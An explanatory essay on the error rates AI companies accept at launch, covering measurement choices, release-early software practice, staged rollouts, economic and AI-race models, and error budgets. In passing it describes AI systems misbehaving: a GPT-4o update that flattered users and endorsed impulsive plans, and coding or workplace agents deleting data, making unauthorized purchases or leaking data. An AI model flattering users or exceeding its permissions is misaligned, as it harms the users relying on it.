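# Release-first practice and the error rates companies accept in AI products

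## What an error rate is and how releasing early became normal

AI products such as chatbots and coding assistants sometimes produce wrong or harmful outputs, and the companies that sell them know this before launch. A chatbot may invent a court case or misjudge a medical question, and a coding assistant may delete files its user wanted to keep. Testing removes only some of these faults, so every launch depends on a judgement about how much failure is tolerable. Who makes that judgement, and on what grounds?

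The *accepted error rate* is the rate of failure at which a company launches a product or keeps it on sale. A company has one even if nobody there has written down a figure, and the company that makes the product usually decides what it is. Many software companies also follow *release-first practice*: they put a product in users' hands early and rely on repairs after launch to fix faults that testing has not removed. This habit, together with pressure from competitors, plausibly pushes accepted error rates up. Checking that requires comparable rates, which are harder to get than they seem.

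### What goes into an error rate

An error rate is the share of outputs, conversations or tasks that fail by a stated definition of failure. The choice of what to count can change which product looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of models used in ChatGPT, gives two error rates for each model in real-world use. GPT-4o got 12.9% of its factual claims wrong, and 20.6% of its responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%, slightly better per claim and slightly worse per response. Length may explain part of this, since an average o3 response held 7.7 correct claims against GPT-4o's 6.8, and a longer answer has more chances to include an error. The rate per claim is more useful to someone who wants a single fact, while the rate per response is more useful to someone who forwards whole answers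 to clients.

The error rate also changes when it is counted by user. OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. Those figures describe users in distress, not mistakes by the chatbot, but mistakes would show a similar difference because a person sends many messages in a week and is counted after a single bad reply. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the error rate per task can be much higher than the rate per step. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, any mistake ruins the task and the mistakes are independent, a task of 50 steps fails about 40% of the time.

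A rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In its explanation of why language models confidently state falsehoods, OpenAI sorts answers to factual questions into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, where the model declines to guess. On one test of such questions, its gpt-5-thinking-mini model abstained 52% of the time and its o4-mini model 1%. Which of the two fails less often depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. In other areas, even experts disagree about what a failure is. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies to people in serious distress agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

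An error rate also depends on the test material. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, gives a 3.0% rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data, for an agent in simulated workplaces. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 8.0% on the same tasks. OpenAI wrote these tasks to be adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so the rates are useful mainly for comparing the two models, not for estimating how often the agent goes wrong in an ordinary office.

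An error rate measures how often errors happen, not how serious they are. A wrong date in a pub quiz and a wrong dose of medicine each count as one error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) grades misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 applies only to acts that form part of a broader plan against the user's interests, and OpenAI had not observed any by GPT-5.6 Sol. A single percentage covering all the levels would not show a buyer how serious the misbehaviour was.

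Even a small error rate can produce many serious errors when a product is widely used. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and 1% of them are wrong, which makes a million errors a day. If one error in a thousand is serious, the chatbot makes 1,000 serious errors a day, although any single answer has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them. If the company then halves the error rate while use triples, serious errors rise to 1,500 a day. The company can accurately say that the product is twice as reliable, and its critics can accurately say that it makes more serious errors than before.

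### Why language models fail differently from ordinary software

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text using probabilities it learned in training. Because chance usually plays a part in the choice, the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. With ordinary programs, a tester can generally expect the same input to give the same result. With a language model, the tester has to estimate how often it fails, and finding rare failures takes a very large number of trials. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, a test of 10,000 questions will miss it about nine times in ten.

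No one has a complete list of failures to test for, either. People ask chatbots about anything, and nobody can write a full specification to check the replies against. One response is to test models on what people really ask. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, and has the candidate model write a new one. It then searches the results for new kinds of failure and estimates how often each will occur. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's real use, the typical estimate for prohibited content was off by a factor of 1.2, which is accurate enough to be useful. But old conversations can't include the uses people will find for a new ability.

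The third difference, and the most awkward for release-first practice, is that a language model is harder to repair without affecting something else. A programmer can usually fix a payment form without touching the login page. Retraining a language model changes numbers that affect all of its behaviour, so a change meant to improve one thing may spoil another. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they may have weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The updated model began to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

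### From boxed software to the perpetual beta

When companies sold software on disks in boxes, fixing it after sale was slow and expensive, so long testing made sense. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, estimated in 1981 that the cost of a fix rises tenfold with each phase of development. A fault that costs $100 to fix during coding would cost $1,000 in testing and $10,000 once customers have the product.

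In *Release Early, Release Often*, the programmer Eric Raymond described the older approach to releasing software, which he had shared: release a version every six months or less often, and debug hard in between so that users meet few faults. Linus Torvalds did the opposite with Linux, a free operating system, and around 1991 sometimes released a new version of its core more than once a day. Raymond explained that more users try more things, so faults surface quickly, and in a large enough crowd somebody will see the fix. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote. The argument relied on many Linux users being programmers who could read and fix the code, and on version numbers that let cautious users stay on a stable release while others risked the newest one. Customers of a commercial chatbot cannot fix it, and they often cannot choose which version they get.

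The web brought early release to the general public. A web service runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can change it for everyone without users having to install anything. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computing books, argued in a 2005 essay that "release early and release often" had turned into "the perpetual beta", with new features arriving monthly, weekly or even daily. The photo site Flickr installed new versions as often as every half hour. Microsoft's business, by contrast, depended on customers upgrading every two to three years.

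"Beta" once meant a test version that a maker gave out before the finished product, but Google's use of the word for its email service, Gmail, left it with very little meaning. Gmail opened in 2004 and for five years carried a beta label, a notice that a product is unfinished and may fail. When Google removed the label in July 2009, Gmail's product director, Coleman (2009), acknowledged jokes about the delay in *Gmail leaves beta, launches "Back to Beta" Labs feature* and wrote that a "beta culture" around web applications had made the word's meaning debatable. He also offered users a setting that put the label back. Vanacore (2009), in *Gmail drops 'beta' label to woo business customers*, reported that Google conceded it mainly wanted to attract business customers. The change did not mark a reliability milestone. Another Google manager, Matt Glotzbach, admitted in remarks reprinted by The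 Next Web that the company had no consistent policy or definition for beta. By then, according to Google, more than 1.75 million companies were using the suite of applications that included Gmail. Customers could not tell from such a label what error rate Google accepted.

By the mid-2010s, the technical name for the practice was *continuous deployment*, which means sending many small software changes to users as soon as they pass automated checks. In *Continuous Integration, Delivery and Deployment*, Shahin, Babar and Zhu (2017) reviewed 69 papers on this and related methods, and they begin by explaining that companies want to move faster because of competition in the software market. InfoQ's *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* reports on a 2015 meeting of ten companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Netflix. Their products received anything from 1,000 updates a day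 to one or two a year, but all ten said they urgently needed to deliver new functions quickly to stay competitive.

They also thought that Boehm's curve had flattened. If a programmer releases two days' work and a user reports a fault the next morning, the programmer still remembers the code, and the $100 fix still costs about $100. This is the best practical case for releasing early, though it comes from companies describing their own methods. InfoQ notes that a fault that surfaces late still costs as much as it ever did, and that products with strict safety requirements may never be able to adopt continuous deployment in full. Researchers have directly measured whether faster release makes ordinary software less reliable. The calculation of repair costs also covers only the maker's costs, and leaves out any harm the fault did to the user before it was fixed.

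Releasing early was already normal when AI companies started. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. OpenAI says its general approach is to start conservatively and improve based on what it learns from real-world use.

### Canary release, A/B test and rollback

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad change to a live service by using a *canary release*, which gives the change to a small share of users first while the engineers watch for trouble. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a new version fails on 20% of requests. If only 5% of traffic goes to that version, the overall failure rate is 1% instead of 20%. The users who get the new version still see one request in five fail, but far fewer people encounter the fault before the engineers catch it.

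*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes an automated staged rollout system at the ride-hailing company Uber. In the paper's sample schedule, a new feature reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and, on the fifth day, everyone. Software continuously compares crashes, logins and orders between users with and without the feature, and halts the rollout if the users with the feature do worse.

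An *A/B test* relies on the same comparison, assigning users at random to the new version or the old one. Zhao and colleagues use an A/B test to find out whether a feature succeeds and a gradual rollout to find out whether it breaks anything. *Rollback* means returning users to the previous version. Uber can turn off a single feature for everyone with a switch in the code. In April 2025, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, having first changed the chatbot's standing instructions as a stopgap. Rollback does not undo the effects of advice that users have already followed.

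These tools are only as good as the measurements they rely on. A crash or a failed login is recorded automatically, but a chatbot's false answer registers as a successful network response, and the user may well like it. In the A/B test of the flattering version of GPT-4o, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI later concluded that the test lacked the signals to reveal the problem.

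### Numbers, blocking evaluations and launch decisions

A company that accepts some failure can set the limit in different ways, some easier for outsiders to check than others. The plainest is a written number. Google's engineers, for example, give a service an error budget, which is the amount of failure allowed in a given period before its developers must slow down changes. Anyone with the number and the measurements can tell whether the company stayed within it.

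A *blocking evaluation* is a test that a product must pass before launch, and it may include a numerical threshold. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that its safety evaluations could block a launch and focused on harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, more to track progress, so a model could do poorly on them and still be released. After the GPT-4o episode, the company promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even where it had only rough measurements. OpenAI has since added blocking evaluations that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it widely.

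A company sometimes accepts an error rate without setting one, by deciding to launch. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and had not set a tolerable rate of it, so managers had to weigh the testers' unease against good results elsewhere. They chose to launch, which OpenAI has since called "the wrong call".

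Published figures do not always show which kind of limit a company used. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of the model's replies in ChatGPT. At a hypothetical 100 million replies a day, violations would rise from 50,000 to 70,000. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate remained low and that the model "meets our safety bar in this area", and released it, but gave no number for the bar. Outsiders can infer that the company accepted a forecast of 0.07%, but not whether 0.1% or 0.5% would have stopped the release.

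## Economic models of when to release an imperfect product

A company that launches a product with a forecast failure rate of 0.07% has in effect decided that removing more failures would cost more than it was worth. Software engineers have built mathematical models of that decision since at least 1980, and economists have extended them to include competitors, repairs after launch and harm to outsiders. In these models, competition can raise or lower the accepted error rate, depending largely on whether it mainly makes delay or mistakes more expensive.

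### One company and no rivals

The numbers in this first model are invented for illustration. A company has a chatbot that gets 5% of its answers wrong. Each week of testing and repair removes the same fraction of the errors that remain, so after t weeks the error rate is

f(t) = f0 · e^(−kt)

where f0 is the starting rate and k is the speed of improvement. With k = 0.2, a week's work removes about 18% of the remaining errors. Each week of delay costs the company v = $10 million, mostly in lost sales. Failures after launch cost it L = $50 billion per unit of error rate, which means $500 million at an error rate of 1% and $50 million at 0.1%.

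The company wants the launch date that minimises its total cost, vt + L·f(t). At first, testing is a bargain: the first week costs $10 million and saves about $450 million in failures. The savings shrink every week, and the company should launch when another week would save only as much as it costs. Testing lowers the error rate at a speed of k·f, so it saves L·k·f a week. Setting that equal to v gives the accepted error rate:

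f* = v / (L·k)

With these numbers, the accepted rate f* is 0.1%, and the company reaches it after about 19.6 weeks. If a rival is about to launch a similar chatbot, delay might cost $20 million a week because customers are signing up elsewhere. The accepted rate then doubles to 0.2%, and the company launches earlier, after about 16.1 weeks.

The starting rate f0 does not appear in the formula for f*, so a company with a worse prototype should test for longer rather than launch with more errors. Starting from 10% instead of 5% would add about three and a half weeks of testing. Anything that lowers the cost of failures to the company raises the rate it accepts, and release-first practice can lower that cost. If quick repairs after launch halve it, L falls to $25 billion and the company accepts 0.2% even without a rival.

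Some errors may remain however long the company tests. If the chatbot's error rate can never fall below 1%, the same calculation applies to the part above 1%, and the company launches at 1.1%. Doubling the cost of delay then raises the accepted rate only to 1.2%. This version is probably more accurate for language models, and in it competition affects the accepted rate much less than the limits of the technology do.

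### Release dates for ordinary software

Goel and Okumoto published a very similar calculation for software in 1980. As Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, set it out, a program contains about a faults, and testers have found a(1 − e^(−bt)) of them by time t. Fixing a fault costs c1 during testing and a larger amount, c2, after release. Each unit of testing time costs c3. The cheapest release date is

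t* = (1/b) · log(ab(c2 − c1)/c3)

At that date the program still contains c3/(b(c2 − c1)) faults. This is the same formula as f* in different notation, with the cost of time divided by the product of the cost of failure and the speed of testing. Goel and Okumoto's c3 includes only the cost of testing. In 1983 Koch and Kubat added a penalty for late release, which is where a rival's effect on sales would belong.

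The ten companies that met in 2015 thought that, under continuous deployment, a fault costs about the same to fix the day after release as the day before. If they were right, c2 − c1 is close to zero and the cheapest plan under the formula is not to test at all. Harm to users also belongs in c2, but a company minimising its own costs will include it only if it expects to pay for it.

A company also has to estimate a and b before release, from the faults its testers have found so far. Nagaraju and Fiondella checked how much this matters, using a published record of 397 software faults. They set the cost of a fault at $100 before release and $15,000 after it, and recalculated the best release date as the data came in. The formula first recommended release after 30,500 units of testing time, much earlier than the best date of 79,397, which they could identify only in hindsight. Releasing at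 30,500 would have cost $2.32 million, about 21% above the minimum, while waiting until 51,000 would have cost less than 0.3% above it. This is a single data set with made-up costs, and they assumed that the program had no faults beyond the 397.

Chatbots fit this model worse than ordinary programs do. In the basic version, a repaired fault stays repaired. Later versions allow for imperfect repairs, but retraining a language model can also create faults that testers had no reason to look for.

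### Selling first and patching later

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, studied how cheap repairs change the release date. A software company pays once to write a patch, however many customers install it, whereas a carmaker that recalls faulty brakes pays to repair each car. A $1 million patch costs $1 per customer for a company with a million customers and one cent per customer for a company with 100 million. So the larger the market, the stronger the incentive to release software early with more bugs and fix them later. In the physical-goods markets that Arora and colleagues used for comparison, market size has no effect on quality.

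In the model, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Longer testing makes customers wait for the product, and some would rather have a buggy version now.

An earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), included a competitor. Of the two firms, the one whose product is worth more to customers always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can start using it sooner and the firm spends more on patching. A higher error rate at launch is therefore not enough to show that competition has hurt customers. This argument works best for faults that a patch can fix and that do little damage in the meantime, which describes a spreadsheet that crashes but not a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine.

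AI companies usually run their products on their own computers. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) compares this arrangement with software that customers run themselves. In the paper, a vendor that hosts its software does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them, even though it bears a larger share of their cost. By the formula for f*, that larger share should lead it to accept fewer defects. The hosting vendor also makes a larger profit, so one possible explanation is that it loses more from each week off the market. Making a company pay for more of its failures may therefore not lower its error rate if the same change also makes delay more costly.

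These economic models assume that the cost of a repair does not grow with the number of users, which is only partly true of AI products. Changing a chatbot's standing instructions costs about the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million. But if the company has a second AI model check every answer, it pays for every check, much as a carmaker pays for each car it repairs, so a larger market does not make the repair cheaper per user.

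### Races to be first

In the patching models, a slow company loses some sales. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner's project counts. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

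If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety s by a small ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, where e is enmity. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because skill then matters more to who wins and lowering safety helps less.

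Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely when teams know how skilled they or their rivals are, because they can tell when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely too. The one exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win against more rivals. In that case, with μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two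 teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

AI companies can learn a lot about their rivals' released products by testing them, but they know less about the models their rivals are still using internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for this gap in a race model by assuming that a firm's new capabilities become visible, and start to produce profits and risks, only after a lag.

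The percentages in the table are not predictions about chatbots. A company that launches its chatbot second can still win customers, and one chatbot's wrong answer does not ruin every other company. A company can also repair its chatbot after launch, which a team in the race cannot do. But as in the race, a company that can see a close competitor has more reason to give up some safety to launch sooner.

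Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons AI labs rush. Each lab wants the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would stretch this to 69 months. Gan took the 18 months as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the relevant result is the size of the gap. The prize accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan holds safety work fixed, however, so the model cannot show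 whether racing labs would test less.

### Launching now or testing first

The model closest to an ordinary AI launch is in *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026). A company can launch in the first of two periods, or spend that period beta testing and decide in the second whether to launch. Its product is either safe or unsafe. A safe product earns a profit in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes harm as soon as it launches, and the company pays its share of the damage and withdraws it. Beta testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only some of the time.

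In a simple two-period model, a single company faces a liability equal to one period's profit and values both periods equally. With only one period, it would launch if the chance of the product being unsafe was below 1/2. With two periods and no useful test, the limit rises to 2/3, because a safe product earns its profit twice while the company can withdraw an unsafe one after a single loss. Release-first practice follows the same logic, since being able to withdraw a product makes a riskier launch worthwhile. Testing affects the company's decision only if it catches more than half of unsafe products. With a weaker test, the company launches immediately or never. A planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would use the same cutoff to judge whether the test was worth waiting for.

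Choi and colleagues then add a rival to the model. A company that launches alone in the first period keeps more than half the market if the other follows later. They attribute this head start to several causes, including the data a company gathers from its users and the difficulty of switching. Suppose that beta testing is perfect, that there is a 55% chance a product is unsafe, and that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe. Launching without testing then loses an average of 0.10 periods of profit, and two companies that cooperated would both wait. But if the first mover keeps 80% of the market, the head start is worth 0.135 periods of profit. That outweighs the expected loss, so both companies launch without testing. If the first mover keeps only 60%, the head start is worth 0.045 and both wait.

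In a middle range, where the head start is worth between half and all of the expected loss, each company launches early if it expects the other to and waits if it expects the other to wait. Both would be better off waiting, but neither can be sure the other will. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and counting such races greatly widens the range of conditions in which companies launch too soon.

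Similar products make the race more likely. If both companies build on similar technology and one product is safe, the other probably is too, so the companies will share a market, which makes a head start more valuable. But similarity can also make companies too slow to launch. When beta testing is poor, each company can learn more by letting the other launch and watching what happens. One or both may then hold back even though their joint profits would be higher if both launched.

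The paper also gives a rule for how much of the damage a company should pay. A company deciding when to launch ignores harm to other people, but it also ignores customers' benefits beyond its own profit. For a single company, these two omissions cancel out if its liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the customers' benefit as a multiple of the company's profit. If an unsafe product would do $900 million of harm and customers gain twice what the company earns, the right liability is $300 million. Full liability would make the company too cautious. Even the right liability does not stop two companies from racing, because launching first still gives a company a head start.

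Several assumptions favour early release. In the model, one period on the market reveals for certain whether a product is safe, and withdrawal ends the harm. A real chatbot's failures can be rare enough to go unnoticed for months, and a product that gets 2% of answers wrong is neither safe nor unsafe in the model's sense. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that the companies in their model choose only when to launch, not how much to spend on safety. The model therefore omits an important way competition might lower error rates.

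### When competition raises quality

A rival raises the cost of failure as well as the cost of delay, because annoyed customers can switch to it. The opening illustration counted only the rival's effect on the cost of delay. Suppose the rival doubles the cost of delay to $20 million a week and quadruples the cost of failures to $200 billion per unit of error rate. The accepted error rate then falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the company tests for about 23 weeks instead of 19.6.

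This can happen only if mistakes affect future business. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market in which many sellers buy answers from AI models, check them and resell them to users. More checking reduces false answers exponentially, as testing does in the illustration, but users cannot see how much a seller checks. A user who gets a false answer leaves for good. Sellers who place no value on future business don't check, however many competitors they have. Sellers who value it enough do check, and they check more when a larger share of users has a lot to lose from an error. In the paper's numerical example, sellers can buy from a model that is wrong 20% of the time or pay six times as much for one that is wrong 13% of the time. They choose the more accurate model once high-stakes users make up roughly a quarter of the market.

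Competition can reduce errors only if users notice them. A programmer whose code will not run notices at once, while someone given a plausible but invented court case may not find out until much later, if ever. Users may even reward a fault, as they seemed to with GPT-4o's flattery. Competition should therefore do more to reduce coding assistants' errors that show up when the code runs than chatbots' errors about facts that few people check.

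Sellers also need a profit margin. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, the price stays above cost because a seller with no profit to lose has no reason to check. Strong price competition can lower quality for a related reason. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models companies that buy access to a large AI model and fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular use. Under some conditions, stronger price competition leads them to fine-tune with less data, which makes their products worse.

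When customers can switch products easily, a head start is less valuable, which weakens the race in Choi and colleagues' model, and a bad reputation is more damaging. Someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions can try another one in a minute, but a business that has built its software around one company's model cannot switch so quickly, and neither can a person whose AI assistant has spent a year learning their habits. As these ties grow, companies have more reason to launch early and less to fear from errors afterwards.

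If users cannot see errors or cannot leave, making the company pay for harm can partly replace the pressure of losing customers. Liability raises L directly, even for a monopolist, but how much depends on how courts treat the company's disclaimers.

Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026) find in *Screening in digital monopolies* that a monopolist selling digital goods invests too little in its highest-quality version. Rivals can also affect quality after release. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used the time software vendors took to patch security flaws as a measure of quality, and found that competition affected it. Vendors in other markets also had an effect if they shared the flaw. An error rate measured only on launch day would miss these effects.

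### Applying the models to AI products

Most of these models treat harm as an accident, but people also misuse AI deliberately. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI model that is equally useful to attackers and defenders. If everyone gets it at once, defenders may gain no advantage. Releasing it to defenders first gives them a head start, which the company has to weigh against the drawbacks of delaying general release. An economic model with a single launch date cannot represent that choice.

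The more basic difficulty is measuring the inputs. Some companies weigh costs against benefits explicitly, as Google's engineers do when they set reliability targets. But an outsider calculating f* for a chatbot would normally have to guess what a week's delay costs, how fast testing removes errors and what failures cost the company.

This makes a shorter testing period hard to interpret. A company may have cut its testing because a rival made delay more expensive, which raises the error rate it accepts, or because testing became faster. In the opening illustration, doubling k to 0.4 cuts testing from 19.6 weeks to about 11.5 and halves the chatbot's error rate at launch to 0.05%.

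## How companies write down the failures they will accept

Google's engineers decide in advance how much a service may fail. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), argues that a service can be too reliable. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. The extra reliability takes money and engineers' time, and each improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before it. Google therefore sets a reliability target for each service and tries to exceed it only slightly.

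### Reliability targets and error budgets

Google usually measures reliability as the share of requests that succeed. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a daily target of 99.99% still meets its target if 250 of them fail. Those 250 failures are its error budget for the day, though Google more often sets budgets by the quarter. If the quarterly target is 99.999% and a single fault makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail, that fault uses a fifth of the budget.

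To choose a target, Google's staff compare what another "nine" would earn with what it would cost. In the chapter's example, a service has revenue of $1 million and every request is worth the same. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% saves 0.09% of requests, worth $900, so it makes sense only if it costs less than that. The next nine would save just $90 and might cost 100 times as much as the previous one. Similarly, in the models of release dates, a company stops testing once another week costs more than it saves.

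The budget also settles disputes between product developers and reliability engineers over how much testing is enough. Google judges the developers largely on how fast they release new features and the engineers on how steadily a service runs. Without an agreed number, the result may depend on who negotiates better. Under the budget, a monitoring system counts the failures, and developers can release changes as long as some budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop while engineers make the service more reliable, so developers who have nearly used up their budget have their own reason to test more.

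*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an imaginary mobile game whose server code changes daily. If the game has failed more than its error budget allows over the past four weeks, the team halts every change except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a post-mortem, a written analysis of what went wrong, which must include at least one top-priority repair. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do next, the chief technology officer decides.

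Google Cloud (2018) warned that if developers keep writing features during a release freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and a run of broken releases will almost inevitably follow. Some teams therefore treat a freeze as a late step. In one policy that Google Cloud describes, reliability engineers first ask developers for help, and block releases only when the service has used up its 30-day error budget and nobody has found the root cause.

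A team can also loosen the target, which enlarges the error budget. Google suggests this as an option for teams struggling to launch new features. The budget therefore limits failures only while the people who want new features agree not to change the target.

### Rivals, features and YouTube

When Google's engineers choose a target for a service, they ask what users expect, whether the service brings in revenue, whether it is free, whether it serves consumers or businesses, and what level of service any competitors provide. Google does not specify how a competitor's reliability should change the target. Presumably, a more reliable competitor would be a reason to raise the target, and a less reliable one would make extra spending harder to justify.

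The need to move quickly also affects how much failure a company accepts. Google's chapter warns, "Too much testing, and you might lose your market." When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower availability target than its business products because YouTube was changing quickly and new features mattered more. For a typical service in its workplace suite, which included Gmail and Calendar, Google might promise 99.9% availability each quarter, with contractual penalties for falling short, and set a stricter target internally.

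In one documented case, Google accepted more failures at YouTube so that it could add features faster. Google doesn't publish the target it chose, and it attributes the decision to YouTube's rapid growth without mentioning a rival. The case is therefore better evidence that delay hurts a company than that competition is the reason it does.

Customers of the same service can also get different reliability targets, or service level objectives (SLOs). Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter from a later book, gives an example with 99.99% availability for premium customers and 99.9% for free ones. The lower target allows ten times as many failures.

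### When the failure is a false answer

Google designed this method for failed requests, and it is hard to apply to a chatbot because a false answer can count as a success. The worked example in *Implementing SLOs* counts a request as failed if the server returns an error code and as successful otherwise. By this measure, a chatbot that received a million questions, returned an error code for 500 and gave false answers to 50,000 would be 99.95% reliable.

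Google also measures correctness by feeding a system data for which engineers already know the right output, then counting how often the system produces it. This works for Google's example, a table of game scores, though engineers must make sure the test data resembles real data. A chatbot's answers are harder to grade. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a second AI model with web access to look for factual errors in answers, and human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the AI grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans.

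A small error budget would be hard to check even with a much better grader. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's answers are false, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. The measured error rate would be about 1.1%, and ten out of every eleven flags would be mistakes. The company might not know whether it was within its budget.

Another problem is that failures differ in severity, which Google acknowledges even for ordinary software. If an app for managing contacts sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers should fix it quickly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down until they have fixed it. A wrong dose of medicine is closer to the leaked contacts than to the missing picture. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will give some dangerous answers every day,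 so a company that shut it down after each one could not keep it running. The company could instead set separate budgets, perhaps 1% for wrong dates and 0.001% for wrong doses. But at that rate, it would have to check about a million answers about doses to find ten wrong ones.

A release freeze would also do less to reduce a chatbot's false answers than to prevent outages. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so halting changes removes their main cause. A chatbot that gives false answers 5% of the time will keep doing so during a freeze, and the fix is often a new model, which is a very large change. Freezing or reversing releases helps mainly when the latest version introduced the fault.

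Google's guidance also recommends loosening a target if a service misses it but customers are happy. That is sensible for slow web pages, because customers notice the delay, but not for false answers they haven't discovered yet. The $900 calculation has the same weakness. A failed request loses revenue, but a false answer may earn the company as much as a true one until customers leave or sue.

The practice of agreeing in advance on an acceptable failure rate carries over best. OpenAI already uses deployment simulation to estimate some failure rates before launch. Before seeing the estimate, it could name the highest rate it would accept, then publish both.

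### Release criteria for AI products

Some advice on AI products recommends setting *release criteria* before launch, which are thresholds that a product should meet for each benefit and each potential harm. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, published such advice in its *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) for teams building a product for one particular use. Its example is a program that writes descriptions of condominiums for sale. The team should ask, among other things, whether the program invents features of the property and whether it leaks private details about past occupants.

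Release criteria can conflict. Suppose the team allows invented features in 1% of descriptions and private details in 0.1%. A filter strict enough to meet the privacy limit might also remove facts needed to describe the property correctly. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* advises teams to map such conflicts, reconsider their thresholds and record the final figures and the reasons for them. A team that puts privacy first might, for example, accept lower accuracy "within acceptable bounds". AWS lets the team set those bounds and choose what to measure.

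A product that misses its release criteria can still go on sale. AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* recommends documenting the limitations that the team cannot fully fix and asking stakeholders to review whether "business objectives still support the release". Google's error budget is stricter on paper, because releases normally stop once it is used up, without a fresh debate about business goals. AWS also tells readers to treat its guidance as considerations, not requirements, and does not intend it for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. If a team followed the advice, its records would show the error rate it first chose, the rate it finally accepted and why it changed its mind. Outsiders would want to know this, but the records are internal and the public will not normally see them.

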